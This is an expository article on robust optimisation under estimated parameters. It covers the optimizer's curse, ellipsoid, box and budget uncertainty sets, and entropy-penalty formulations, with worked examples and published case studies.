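# Robust Optimisation with Estimated Parameters: Uncertainty Sets, Penalties and How Large to Make Them

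## Acting on estimated parameters

Robust optimisation is a branch of applied mathematics for making decisions that depend on uncertain numbers, which are often estimates. For example, a shop estimates demand before setting prices, and an investor estimates returns before choosing a portfolio. Treating the estimates as exact and picking whatever looks best tends to favour options whose estimates happen to be too high. Robust methods try to correct for this by guarding against a set of parameter values near the estimate or by penalising each option for the uncertainty in its estimate.

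### The decision problem

A decision-maker picks a vector x from a set of allowed decisions and earns

θ'x − c(x).

Here the parameter θ is a vector of d unknown numbers, θ'x is the sum θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, and c(x) is a cost that the decision-maker knows exactly. If x is the amount put into each of d activities, θ is the payoff per unit of each. If the decision is to choose one option from a list, x has a 1 for the chosen option and zeros elsewhere, and the components of θ are the values of the options.

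The form only requires the payoff to be linear in the unknown numbers, so it covers more problems than it seems to. Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, use it to allocate coupons to customer types and to site depots for drones that carry defibrillators. They also use it for personalised pricing, where revenue is not linear in the price, by adding a variable for the nonlinear term.

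The decision-maker never sees θ. What she has is an estimate θ̂, computed from n observations, whose error is Gaussian:

θ̂ − θ ~ N(0, V).

The diagonal entries of the error covariance V are the squared standard errors of the components, and the off-diagonal entries are the covariances between their errors. For any decision x fixed in advance, the error in its estimated payoff is (θ̂ − θ)'x, which is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation √(x'Vx). The estimated payoff of a large stake in a poorly measured component is therefore very noisy.

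The plug-in rule picks the x that maximises θ̂'x − c(x), without using V. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, call it "estimate-then-optimize", and the economist Charles Manski calls it "as-if optimization", because the decision-maker acts as if the estimates were the truth. The rule is popular because it turns the uncertain problem into an ordinary one, so any software for the ordinary problem can solve it. However, *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) shows that when the data can only place a payoff between bounds, the plug-in rule can do worse than an available alternative, however large the sample.

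A small example will serve throughout. There are two activities, with estimated payoffs per unit of 1.0 and 0.6. The errors are independent, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.2, so V has 0.64 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The payoff is θ'x minus half the squared length of x, that is

θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ − ½(x₁² + x₂²),

so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the one before. Setting the derivative to zero for each activity gives x₁ = θ̂₁ and x₂ = θ̂₂, and the plug-in decision is x = (1.0, 0.6).

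The plug-in decision puts more than 60% of the total into activity one, whose standard error is four times that of activity two. The estimate for activity one is only 1.25 standard errors above zero, compared with 3 for activity two. The apparent payoff of the decision is ½(1.0² + 0.6²) = 0.68. By the formula above, its standard error is √(0.64 + 0.0144), or about 0.81, and activity one accounts for 98% of the variance. Swapping the two standard errors would not change the plug-in decision.

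### Where the Gaussian error comes from

In the simplest case, θ̂ is the mean of n independent observations with finite variance. By the central limit theorem, its error is then roughly Gaussian for large n, whatever the distribution of a single observation. Stanford's lecture notes *Consistency and asymptotic normality of the MLE* (2016) work through the case of Poisson counts with mean λ. A single count has variance λ, so the average of n counts has variance λ/n, and for large n its distribution is close to N(λ, λ/n).

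Few estimates are plain averages, but many behave like one. The maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable, has approximately the distribution N(θ, 1/(nI(θ))), where the Fisher information I(θ) measures how much one observation tells us about θ. The standard error thus shrinks like 1/√n, and V like 1/n. Among other conditions, the true value must not be at the edge of its permitted range, and the likelihood must be smooth. Iyengar and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider family, estimates that minimise an average loss over the sample. They write the error as an average of n contributions, one per observation, plus a remainder that becomes negligible as n grows. Ordinary regression coefficients are approximately Gaussian too, and Gupta and colleagues justify their Gaussian assumption by the wide range of estimates for which this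 holds.

A Bayesian analysis leads to the same bell curve. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for θ before the data are seen, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The prior matters less as n grows. According to another set of Stanford notes, the posterior for large n is roughly normal, centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with variance 1/(nI(θ̂)).

The statement "θ̂ − θ is N(0, V)" can be read in two ways. In the sampling view, θ is fixed and θ̂ is random, since another sample would have given another estimate. In the posterior view, the data are fixed, so θ̂ is a known number and θ is random. Applied work often switches between the two views. *Robust Portfolio Optimization*, a section of Palomar's textbook on portfolios, first treats the estimate as random around the true value, then, for convenience, models the true value as random around the estimate. The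 formula stays the same because the Gaussian density is symmetric in θ̂ and θ, but the switch assumes a prior that is flat over the region that matters. This assumption is harmless for some questions, but it matters for what follows.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision-maker who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and each has an independent, unbiased estimate with a standard error of one. The largest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With standard error σ, the average disappointment is 0.85σ. It also grows with the number of options, though ever more slowly. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints Smith and Winkler's figures, which include 0.56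 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

The average disappointment can never be negative. The proof takes two inequalities and covers the general problem as well as a list of options. Let W(x) = θ'x − c(x) be the true payoff and Ŵ(x) = θ̂'x − c(x) the apparent one. Let b be the truly best decision and p the plug-in decision.

1. Ŵ(p) ≥ Ŵ(b), because p is by definition the best decision under the estimate.
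2. Over repeated samples Ŵ(b) averages W(b), because b does not depend on the data and the estimate is unbiased.
3. So Ŵ(p) averages at least W(b), and W(b) ≥ W(p) because b is truly best.

On average, the apparent payoff of the plug-in decision is therefore at least as high as the best achievable payoff, and its true payoff is at most that. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that gives the proof for a list of options, adds that the average disappointment is zero only when the decision-maker is certain to choose the best option. The same steps give a slightly stronger result: average disappointment is at least W(b) minus the average of W(p), which is the average regret, the payoff lost by not taking the best decision.

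Regret and valuation error can differ greatly. If three options are all worth zero, every choice is equally good, so there is no regret and the whole 0.85 is valuation error. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse lies in an over-optimistic estimate of value and need not involve a bad decision. He accepts the comparison with the winner's curse in bidding, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

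In other problems, estimation error makes the decision itself worse. Gupta and colleagues simulate 100 yes-or-no projects, of which 14 are worth +1 and 86 are worth −1, with three noisy observations of each (variance 2 per observation). The plug-in rule accepts every project whose average observation is positive. Its apparent value is 18.36 and its true value is 2.97, while perfect knowledge would earn 14. Normal tables show that the rule accepts, on average, about 12.5 of the good projects but also about 9.5 of the bad ones, because there are so many bad ones.

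The curse weakens when options truly differ in value, because they are easier to tell apart. For three options truly worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with unit standard errors, the 2006 paper gave disappointments that fall quickly as Δ grows. Those numbers were wrong because of a simulation error, which Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

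| Separation Δ | Average disappointment, as first printed | Corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When the options are one standard error apart, the decision-maker picks the best one nearly three times in four but still overestimates its value by more than half a standard error. The uncorrected column is still in circulation, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

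The bias also depends on the correlation between the errors, which is one reason to keep the whole matrix V and not just the standard errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each high or low by a fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time. If they are perfectly positively correlated, the chance falls to 50% and the bias disappears. Negative correlation makes the bias larger than it is with independent errors.

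For problems with a smooth, curved payoff, Iyengar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Their general result excludes linear problems, which lack the curvature it relies on. In one such problem, a choice between equally good options, the disappointment is a multiple of the standard error, so it falls only like 1/√n and quadrupling the sample halves it.

### The curse in the two-activity example

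With the quadratic cost, the average payoffs can be compared exactly. The plug-in decision is θ̂ itself, and its apparent payoff is ½(θ̂₁² + θ̂₂²). The square of a noisy estimate equals, on average, the true square plus the error variance, so the apparent payoff exceeds the best attainable one by an average of ½(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.34. The true payoff of the plug-in decision falls short of the best by the same average amount. The average disappointment, meaning the gap between apparent and true payoff, is therefore 0.68 for any true θ.

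The apparent payoff in the example was also 0.68, so subtracting the average disappointment gives the plug-in decision a bias-corrected value of zero, the same as doing nothing, x = (0, 0). By activity, the corrected value is 0.50 − 0.64 = −0.14 for activity one and 0.18 − 0.04 = +0.14 for activity two, so activity one, the larger stake, looks like a loss.

With a flat prior, the posterior for θ is Gaussian and centred on θ̂. Since the payoff is linear in θ, the posterior expected payoff of x = (1.0, 0.6) is exactly 0.68, with no disappointment to subtract. Both this calculation and the sampling one are correct, but they give quite different answers because the sampling view averages over redrawn data with θ fixed, while the posterior view averages over θ given the observed data.

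*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) explains when to correct for selection in online experiments at Meta. A Bayesian analysis needs no extra correction if a company tests many different product changes, each with its own true effect, and launches those that do well. It needs one if the company tests a single change repeatedly and looks only at the tests that passed.

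There is a catch in the case with many changes, which is that the prior has to be right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* makes the point well: the guarantee of no disappointment holds only if the analyst's prior matches the distribution from which the true values came. A flat prior hardly ever does. Taken literally, it treats a payoff per unit of 1,000 as no less plausible than a payoff of 1. When the true values really are spread very widely compared with the noise, picking the wrong option from a list becomes rare and the two views nearly agree. For activity two, three standard errors from zero, the prior would have to be fairly opinionated to change much. For activity one it could change a great deal, and two estimates are too few to say what the prior should be. (An informative prior pulls noisy estimates towards its centre, and that kind of shrinkage is the remedy Smith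 and Winkler themselves proposed.)

### Estimation error and the randomness of outcomes

An activity can disappoint even when its estimate is accurate, because its payoff is random. Smith and Winkler distinguish an option's true value, which is its expected payoff under an unlimited analysis, from its realised value, which is a single random draw around the true value. V describes only the difference between the estimate and the true value.

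Suppose the estimate for activity one is the average of 25 past outcomes, each with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 4/√25 = 0.8, as in the example. With 100 outcomes it would be 0.4, and with 2,500 it would be 0.08. However many past outcomes are averaged, the next one will still have a standard deviation of 4 around its mean, so for a single run of the activity an error of 0.8 is perhaps too small to matter. Over 100 runs with the same x, the randomness of outcomes largely averages out, leaving a standard deviation of 0.4 in the mean payoff per unit. The estimation error of 0.8 does not average out, because every run relies on the same estimate.

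Someone who dislikes fluctuating outcomes can include that dislike in the cost c(x), as investors do when they subtract a multiple of a portfolio's variance from its expected return. This is easy to confuse with guarding against estimation error, because both often use the same matrix up to scale. If Σ is the covariance of returns, the error covariance of their estimated means is usually Σ divided by the number of observations. *Robust Portfolio Optimization* gives this as the typical choice for the shape of an uncertainty set, the collection of parameter values a robust decision guards against.

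More data does not remove every error in an estimate, either. The error model N(0, V) assumes that errors average zero, and a fitted model of the wrong form breaks that assumption. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveys 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that estimate a model and then optimise against it. Of these, 53 evaluated the resulting decision with a model-based estimate, including 35 that used the same fitted model. The paper also simulates assigning refugees to cities, in a setting built so that no assignment could beat a random one. The model-based method still reported employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%, though after seeing the criticism, the team behind one matching algorithm established gains by a method that does not rely on the model.

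Using one part of the data to choose and another to judge the choice removes the curse when errors are pure noise. It fails here, as a toy case from the same paper shows. The outcome of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, reaches 1 at a dose of 0.9, then drops to zero at the full dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin and gets a slope of 0.95. The line fits well almost everywhere, so the analyst recommends the full dose, where the predicted outcome is 0.95 but the actual outcome is zero. Every half of the data gives the same line, so V is also zero.

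## Optimising against the worst parameter in a set

In the dose example V was zero, so it gave no warning of the error. Where the Gaussian model does hold, V shows how far θ may lie from θ̂ and in which directions. A robust rule uses this by fixing an uncertainty set U around the estimate and choosing the decision whose worst payoff over the set is highest:

maximise over x the minimum over θ in U of θ'x − c(x).

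Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) gave the general definition of this problem, called the robust counterpart of the original problem. The idea of judging a decision by its worst outcome is older. Delage (2024), in *Quantitative Risk Management Using Robust Optimization*, traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who borrowed it from the theory of zero-sum games.

### The worst case over an ellipsoid

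A Gaussian density is constant along ellipsoids centred on its mean, so the natural set for Gaussian errors is an ellipsoid around the estimate:

(θ − θ̂)'V⁻¹(θ − θ̂) ≤ κ².

The radius κ is measured in standard errors. In the two-activity example, the set is an ellipse centred on (1.0, 0.6) that extends 0.8κ to either side for activity one and 0.2κ for activity two.

The worst value of θ'x over this set has a simple formula. Let V^½ be the symmetric square root of V, so that V^½V^½ = V, and let |y| be the length of a vector y.

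1. Write θ = θ̂ + V^½u. The condition that θ lies in the ellipsoid becomes |u| ≤ κ, because the two square roots cancel against V⁻¹.
2. The payoff becomes θ'x = θ̂'x + u'(V^½x), and only the last term depends on u.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, u'(V^½x) is at least −|u| times |V^½x|. This is at least −κ√(x'Vx), since the length of V^½x is √(x'Vx).
4. The bound is attained when u points directly against V^½x and has length κ, that is, when u = −κV^½x/√(x'Vx).

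So the worst value is

θ̂'x − κ√(x'Vx),

and the parameter that produces it is

θ* = θ̂ − κVx/√(x'Vx).

The square root is the standard error of the estimated payoff, so the robust rule ranks decisions by their estimated payoff minus κ standard errors. When the choice is one option from a list, the rule selects the one with the highest θ̂ᵢ − κσᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard error of option i. A decision-maker choosing one unit of a single activity would switch from activity one to activity two once κ passed two-thirds.

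The worst parameter θ* depends on the decision. With independent errors, component i falls by κVᵢᵢxᵢ/√(x'Vx), so the largest reductions come where the decision puts a large amount on an activity whose payoff is poorly estimated. For the plug-in decision (1.0, 0.6) with κ = 1, the worst parameter is about (0.21, 0.57). Activity one loses almost four-fifths of its estimated payoff and activity two loses 5%. The plug-in decision would then earn −0.13, compared with an apparent payoff of 0.68.

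### Why the problem is cheap to solve

The robust problem starts with infinitely many values of θ to check for every x, and the formula replaces them with one term. That term is κ times the length of V^½x. Lengths are convex functions, so if the cost c is convex too, the objective is concave and has no false peaks where an algorithm could get stuck. Adding a variable t for the length turns the problem into

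maximise θ̂'x − κt − c(x) subject to |V^½x| ≤ t.

The points (y, t) with |y| ≤ t form the second-order cone. A second-order cone programme has a linear objective and constraints that require linear expressions in the variables to lie in such cones. The example's quadratic cost can be written in this form by replacing ½|x|² with a variable w and requiring |(√2·x, w − 1)| ≤ w + 1. Squaring both sides reduces this constraint to ½|x|² ≤ w.

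Interior-point algorithms solve these programmes with about as much computation as linear programmes of similar size require (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*). In an example from *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008), an investor divides money between ten assets and cash, trading off expected return against the probability of a loss. Solving eight versions of the problem with the exact loss probability took 5.2 hours on a laptop, while 600 robust versions, 200 of them with ellipsoids, took just under ten minutes.

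Problems are harder to solve when decisions must be whole numbers, because the solver then has to handle a cone constraint while searching over combinations. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) describes a workaround that keeps the original type of problem. The method solves the problem for a short list of parameter values, finds the value in the set that hurts the solution most, adds it to the list, and repeats until no value in the set hurts the solution more than the listed ones do. According to the guide, this often takes only a few rounds.

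### The example, and when the rule does nothing

For the two activities with κ = 1, the robust rule maximises

1.0x₁ + 0.6x₂ − √(0.64x₁² + 0.04x₂²) − ½(x₁² + x₂²).

Let s be the square root. Setting the derivatives to zero gives x₁ = 1.0/(1 + 0.64/s) and x₂ = 0.6/(1 + 0.04/s). These agree with the definition of s when s is about 0.243, so the decision is x = (0.275, 0.515). The stake in activity one is almost three-quarters below its plug-in value, and the stake in activity two is about a seventh below. The guaranteed payoff over the ellipse is 0.17, compared with −0.13 for the plug-in decision, but the estimated payoff falls from 0.68 to 0.41.

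The worst parameter for this decision is also (0.275, 0.515). With the quadratic cost, the best decision for a known θ is θ itself, and its payoff is ½|θ|². The problem is concave in x and linear in θ, so swapping the maximum and the minimum does not change its value. The robust decision is therefore the plug-in decision for the least favourable parameter, which is the point of the ellipse closest to the origin.

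The ellipse includes the origin when θ̂'V⁻¹θ̂ ≤ κ². That closest point is then zero, and the rule is to do nothing. The same result holds beyond the quadratic case, provided that doing nothing is allowed and free and that no decision has a negative cost. If θ = 0 is in the set, the worst-case value of θ'x is at most zero for every decision x, so no decision can do better than doing nothing.

Conversely, suppose θ̂'V⁻¹θ̂ = q² with q > κ. A small stake x = εV⁻¹θ̂ has an estimated value of εq² and a standard error of εq, so its worst value is εq(q − κ), which is positive. The quadratic term subtracts only an amount of order ε², so the stake is worth taking when ε is small enough. In the example, q² = 1.0²/0.64 + 0.6²/0.04 = 10.56, and the decision reaches zero at κ = 3.25.

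Statisticians use the same quantity, θ̂'V⁻¹θ̂, to test the hypothesis that every component of θ is zero. The robust rule acts only when this quantity exceeds κ². When θ is zero, the quantity averages d, so a κ large enough to stop the rule from acting on two worthless activities would not stop it from acting on a hundred. An investor who must stay fully invested cannot do nothing, so increasing κ moves her towards the portfolio with the smallest standard error.

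### Boxes and budgets

Before ellipsoidal sets were used, Soyster (1973) studied linear programmes (problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) whose coefficients were known only to lie in given sets. His robust version was also a linear programme, with every coefficient at its worst value. Delage recounts that the idea did not catch on at first because people thought it too conservative.

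The corresponding set for payoffs is a box, in which each θᵢ ranges over its own interval θ̂ᵢ ± κσᵢ regardless of the others. The worst value of θ'x is then θ̂'x − κ(σ₁|x₁| + … + σ_d|x_d|), which is a sum of one term per activity. With the quadratic cost and a positive estimate, the best stake is xᵢ = θ̂ᵢ − κσᵢ, or zero if that is negative. For κ = 1, the best stakes are (0.2, 0.4).

| Radius κ | Ellipsoid decision | Box decision |
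|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.000, 0.600) | (1.0, 0.6) |
| 1 | (0.275, 0.515) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| 2 | (0.051, 0.278) | (0, 0.2) |
| 3 | (0.006, 0.054) | (0, 0) |
| 3.25 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The box drops activity one at κ = 1.25 and activity two at κ = 3. With independent errors, the ellipsoid keeps both until κ = 3.25, though in very different proportions from the plug-in rule. Just below that value, the stake in activity one is about a tenth of the stake in activity two. The box is more cautious partly because it is larger, since an ellipsoid of radius κ fits inside the box with the same κ and touches each of its faces.

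The rest comes from how the two sets treat joint errors. The box includes the case where all the estimates are κ standard errors too high together. For independent estimates, the chance that all are at least one standard error too high is about 2.5% with two estimates and about one in a hundred million with ten. At κ = 1, the deduction for the plug-in decision is 0.80 + 0.12 = 0.92 with the box and 0.81 with the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's deduction would also be 0.92 if the two errors were perfectly correlated, so using a box amounts to assuming that all errors move together in the harmful direction.

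That assumption removes any gain from spreading a stake over several activities. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show this in an example with 150 shares, where the uncertain quantity is next year's return itself and not an estimated mean. The expected value of a dollar invested rises steadily from 1.15 for share 1 to 1.20 for share 150, and the standard deviation rises from 0.024 to 0.29. The box puts everything into share 1, which has the best worst case. The ellipsoid with radius 1.5 puts the same amount into every share. From their formulas, the equal portfolio has an expected value of 1.175 and a standard deviation of 0.017. The box portfolio, at 1.150 and 0.024, is worse on both counts, so here the extra caution bought no safety at all. (Independent returns make diversification as effective as it can be, which flatters the ellipsoid.)

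The ellipsoid limits the sum of squared errors. With independent errors, one estimate can be off by the full κ standard errors if the others are exact, or all d can be off by κ/√d standard errors at once. The ellipsoid also accounts for correlations, which is an advantage if V is right. If the decision-maker knows the standard errors but has little idea of the correlations, the box needs less information and may better reflect what they know.

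Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed a set between the two. Each coefficient has its own interval, as in a box, but the total deviation, counted in full half-widths, cannot exceed a budget Γ. If Γ is a whole number, the worst case is that the Γ most damaging coefficients go fully wrong and the rest stay at their estimates. A budget of zero gives the plug-in rule and a budget of d gives the box. To compute the deduction, let mᵢ = κσᵢ|xᵢ| be the damage from coefficient i. The sum of the Γ largest mᵢ equals the minimum over w ≥ 0 of

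Γw + Σ max(mᵢ − w, 0).

This requires only linear constraints and a few extra variables, so a linear programme stays linear, and the usual software can still handle a problem with whole-number decisions. With κ = 1 and Γ = 1, the decision in the running example is (0.2, 0.6). Activity one has the larger potential damage, 0.16 against 0.12, so it takes the whole deduction, and activity two keeps its plug-in stake as if its estimate were exact. This seems a little arbitrary with two activities, but less so with two hundred.

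Bertsimas and colleagues compared the shapes in their ten-asset problem, using 300 months of returns. When the historical returns described the future exactly, the ellipsoid came close to the exact solution, whose loss probability was at most 2–3% lower. The budget set was noticeably more conservative. They then multiplied every return by a random factor within 2% of one and re-evaluated the same portfolios. The budget set's results barely changed, the ellipsoid's worsened substantially, and the exact solution always did worse than one of the robust portfolios. The ellipsoid relies on the estimated mean and covariance, so errors in those estimates affect it more.

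More recent work chooses the set's shape from data. *Which Directions Matter?* (Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a long list of directions in which the parameters might be wrong and a limit on how many the set may cover. Finding the best selection is computationally hard, but repeatedly adding the direction that most improves average coverage is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

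### When the uncertain numbers sit in a constraint

So far a bad parameter has meant a lower payoff. When the uncertain numbers are in a constraint, such as a'x ≤ b for the use of some resource, a bad parameter can make the plan impossible to carry out. Optimal plans usually use up some resource completely. If the estimate of a has a symmetric error, a plan fixed in advance that exactly meets the limit under the estimate will exceed it half the time.

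The derivation above carries over with the sign reversed. The robust version of the constraint is

â'x + κ√(x'Vx) ≤ b,

where â is the estimate of a and V its error covariance. For a plan fixed in advance, Gaussian errors break this constraint with probability 0.13% at κ = 3. The optimizer's curse raises the figure when the plan comes from the same data, since the optimiser favours activities whose resource use looks too low.

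Delage gives a small example in which a company makes drugs from an active agent that it extracts from two raw materials. The best plan under the estimates uses only the second material and earns $8,820. If that material yields 2% less agent than expected, profit falls by 22% to $6,889. The robust plan protects against errors of up to 0.5% in the yield of the first material and 2% in that of the second. It uses only the first material and earns at least $8,295 for any yields within those ranges, which is 6% less than the original plan's expected profit.

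Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for the same weakness in 90 linear programmes from NETLIB, a public library of realistic test problems. The library does not record which coefficients are exact, so they guessed. They treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equality constraint or equalled a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, and treated the rest, such as 8.598819, as uncertain. They then took the optimal solution from a commercial solver, changed each uncertain coefficient at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the solution still satisfied the constraints.

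In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution broke some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In the problem-by-problem results, which Delage reprints, a constraint is unreliable if it has more than a 2% chance of failing by over 5%. With errors of up to 1%, 27 problems had unreliable constraints. The worst case was PILOT4, where errors of 0.01% led to a violation of 210,000%.

One constraint in PILOT4 shows how such small errors can matter. It requires one total to exceed another by at least 23.4, and at the optimal solution each total is about 105,000. An error of 0.1% in the uncertain coefficients can shift the difference by about 105, or 450% of the requirement. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, give the error as 0.01%, but a shift of that size requires 0.1%.

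They then solved the fragile problems again with box and ellipsoidal sets, which gave similar results. Protecting against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. This is good evidence that a nearly optimal solution can be safe when the optimal one is fragile, but the errors in the test were hypothetical and tiny. In the running example, the standard errors are a third of the estimate for activity two and four-fifths for activity one, and protecting against errors that large worsens the objective substantially.

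The shape of the uncertainty set mattered more in an antenna design problem in the 2002 paper. The designer sets weights on 40 rings to minimise the signal in unwanted directions. The ordinary solution had an unwanted signal of 0.018 when the weights were exact, but random errors of 0.1% in the weights raised it to between 97 and 536. The box design achieved 0.110 and the ellipsoidal design 0.065, and both stayed close to those levels even with errors 20 times larger than planned. At that error level the ellipsoidal design broke a constraint by up to 0.009, while the box design broke none.

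Bertsimas and Sim called the loss in the objective the "price of robustness" and measured it on a knapsack problem. There are 200 items with values between 16 and 77 and estimated weights between 20 and 29, and the task is to pack the most valuable selection into a capacity of 4,000. Each weight may be wrong by up to 10%. Ignoring the errors gives a value of 5,592. Full protection, with a budget of 200, gives 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. A budget of about 37 loses only 1.54% and, if the errors are independent and symmetric, keeps the chance of exceeding the capacity below 0.57%.

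Intermediate protection worsens the objective only slightly here because independent errors largely cancel. The optimal selection has roughly 160 items, whose combined error has a standard deviation of at most about 31, less than 1% of the capacity. The box set reserves about 9% of the capacity for errors.

The saving shrinks when there are few uncertain coefficients. For a 1% chance of violation, the budget has to be about 1 + 2.33√n, where n is the number of uncertain coefficients. This is about 34 when n is 200 and more than 8 when n is 10. When n is 5, the formula gives more than 5, so the budget set is the same as the box.

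## Subtracting a penalty for estimation error

An uncertainty set has a sharp boundary. With κ = 1, the robust rule gives full weight to a parameter value 0.99 standard errors from the estimate and none to one at 1.01. A softer rule includes every value of θ but gives less weight to implausible ones. For Gaussian errors, this means subtracting a multiple of x'Vx from the estimated payoff.

### An opponent who pays for departures

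Take the posterior view with a flat prior, so that θ has the distribution N(θ̂, V), and call this distribution Q. After the decision-maker chooses x, an imagined opponent may replace Q with any other distribution P in order to make her expected payoff low. The opponent pays for the change according to its relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = the average, under P, of log(p(θ)/q(θ)),

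where p and q are the two densities. Relative entropy is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Shifting a one-dimensional Gaussian by k standard errors without changing its spread costs k²/2, so small shifts are cheap and large ones expensive. The opponent chooses P to minimise

E_P[θ'x] + (1/λ)D(P‖Q),

where E_P is the average under P. The penalty weight λ sets the price, and a larger λ makes departures from Q cheaper. The solution takes four steps.

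1. Define a distribution P* with density q(θ)exp(−λθ'x)/Z. The constant Z is the average of exp(−λθ'x) under Q, which makes the density integrate to one. Compared with Q, P* puts more weight on parameters that give x a low payoff.
2. For any P, log(p/p*) = log(p/q) + λθ'x + log Z. Averaging under P and dividing by λ gives E_P[θ'x] + (1/λ)D(P‖Q) = (1/λ)D(P‖P*) − (1/λ)log Z.
3. The left side is the opponent's objective. On the right, only D(P‖P*) depends on P, and its lowest value is zero, at P = P*. So the opponent picks P*, and the minimum is −(1/λ)log Z.
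4. Under Q, θ'x is Gaussian with mean θ̂'x and variance x'Vx. The average of exp(−λW) for a Gaussian W with mean m and variance v is exp(−λm + λ²v/2), so the minimum equals

θ̂'x − (λ/2)x'Vx.

The decision-maker then chooses x to maximise this expression minus the known cost c(x).

The opponent could have chosen a distribution of any shape, but P* is N(θ̂ − λVx, V), which is Q with a shifted mean. This shift lowers the expected payoff by λx'Vx. The entropy charge offsets half of that reduction, leaving a deduction of (λ/2)x'Vx.

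In the running example, setting the derivatives to zero gives x₁ = 1.0/(1 + 0.64λ) and x₂ = 0.6/(1 + 0.04λ). For λ = 2 the decision is (0.439, 0.556). The penalty reduces the plug-in stake in activity one by more than half and the stake in activity two by about 7%.

These formulas can also be derived from a prior instead of a penalty. If the decision-maker believed, before seeing the data, that each θᵢ was Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ, her posterior mean for θᵢ would be θ̂ᵢ/(1 + λVᵢᵢ). With this quadratic cost, the best stake equals the posterior mean, so λ = 2 gives the same decision as a prior with a standard deviation of 0.71 and no penalty. A decision-maker who already uses such a prior and also subtracts the penalty shrinks her stakes twice, which she may not intend.

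### Exponential utility and the multiplier model

The expression −(1/λ)log E[exp(−λW)], which appeared in step 3 with W = θ'x, is the sure amount that a person with the utility function −exp(−λW) finds exactly as good as the random amount W. A Bayesian with this utility function and no imagined opponent would therefore make the same decision as someone who fears a wrong distribution and penalises entropy at a rate of 1/λ, so an observer could not tell them apart by their choices. The Bayesian's aversion to a given gamble, measured by λ, does not depend on her wealth.

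The connection first appeared in control engineering. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, studied how to steer a linear system with random noise when the criterion is the average of an exponential of a quadratic function. The best controller under a plain quadratic criterion does not depend on the size of the noise, but Jacobson's controllers depend on the noise covariance. They match the solutions of noise-free games in which a second player either helps or opposes the controller. Engineers call this approach risk-sensitive control.

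Economists know the rule as the multiplier model, after Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Robust control and model uncertainty*. The multiplier is the price 1/λ, which acts as a Lagrange multiplier on a limit on entropy. (Readers who go to this literature should watch the notation. Hansen and Sargent often write θ for the price of entropy, and some of their co-authors write κ.)

A payoff can be uncertain in two ways, so the deduction depends on which distributions the opponent may change. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) sets out two static problems. In the first, the opponent may change only the distribution of the parameter, as in the derivation above. In the second, the opponent may also change the distribution of outcomes for a given parameter, and the deduction then depends on the variance of the outcome itself.

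The difference can be large. In the earlier illustration with 25 past outcomes, the error variance for activity one is 0.64, while the variance of a single future outcome is 16 + 0.64 = 16.64. For one run of the activity with λ = 2, the stake is 0.44 if the opponent may change only the parameter's distribution and 0.03 if the opponent may also change the outcome's distribution. Someone who wants protection from estimation error alone should use V. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* similarly treats doubt about the prior separately from doubt about the statistical model.

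### Converting between the penalty and the set

Instead of charging for entropy, one can cap it and let the opponent choose any P with D(P‖Q) ≤ r. Write s for √(x'Vx), the standard error of the estimated payoff. By the result above, every such P satisfies, for every λ,

E_P[θ'x] ≥ θ̂'x − (λ/2)s² − r/λ.

The right side is highest at λ = √(2r)/s, where it equals θ̂'x − √(2r)·s. The opponent can reach this bound, because the shifted Gaussian for that λ has an entropy of λ²s²/2 = r. So the entropy ball gives the same worst case as an ellipsoid with radius

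κ = √(2r).

An entropy limit of 0.5 corresponds to κ = 1 and a limit of 2 to κ = 2. If the payoff is linear in θ, an opponent who can choose any distribution in the ball can lower the payoff no further than one who can only move a single point within an ellipsoid.

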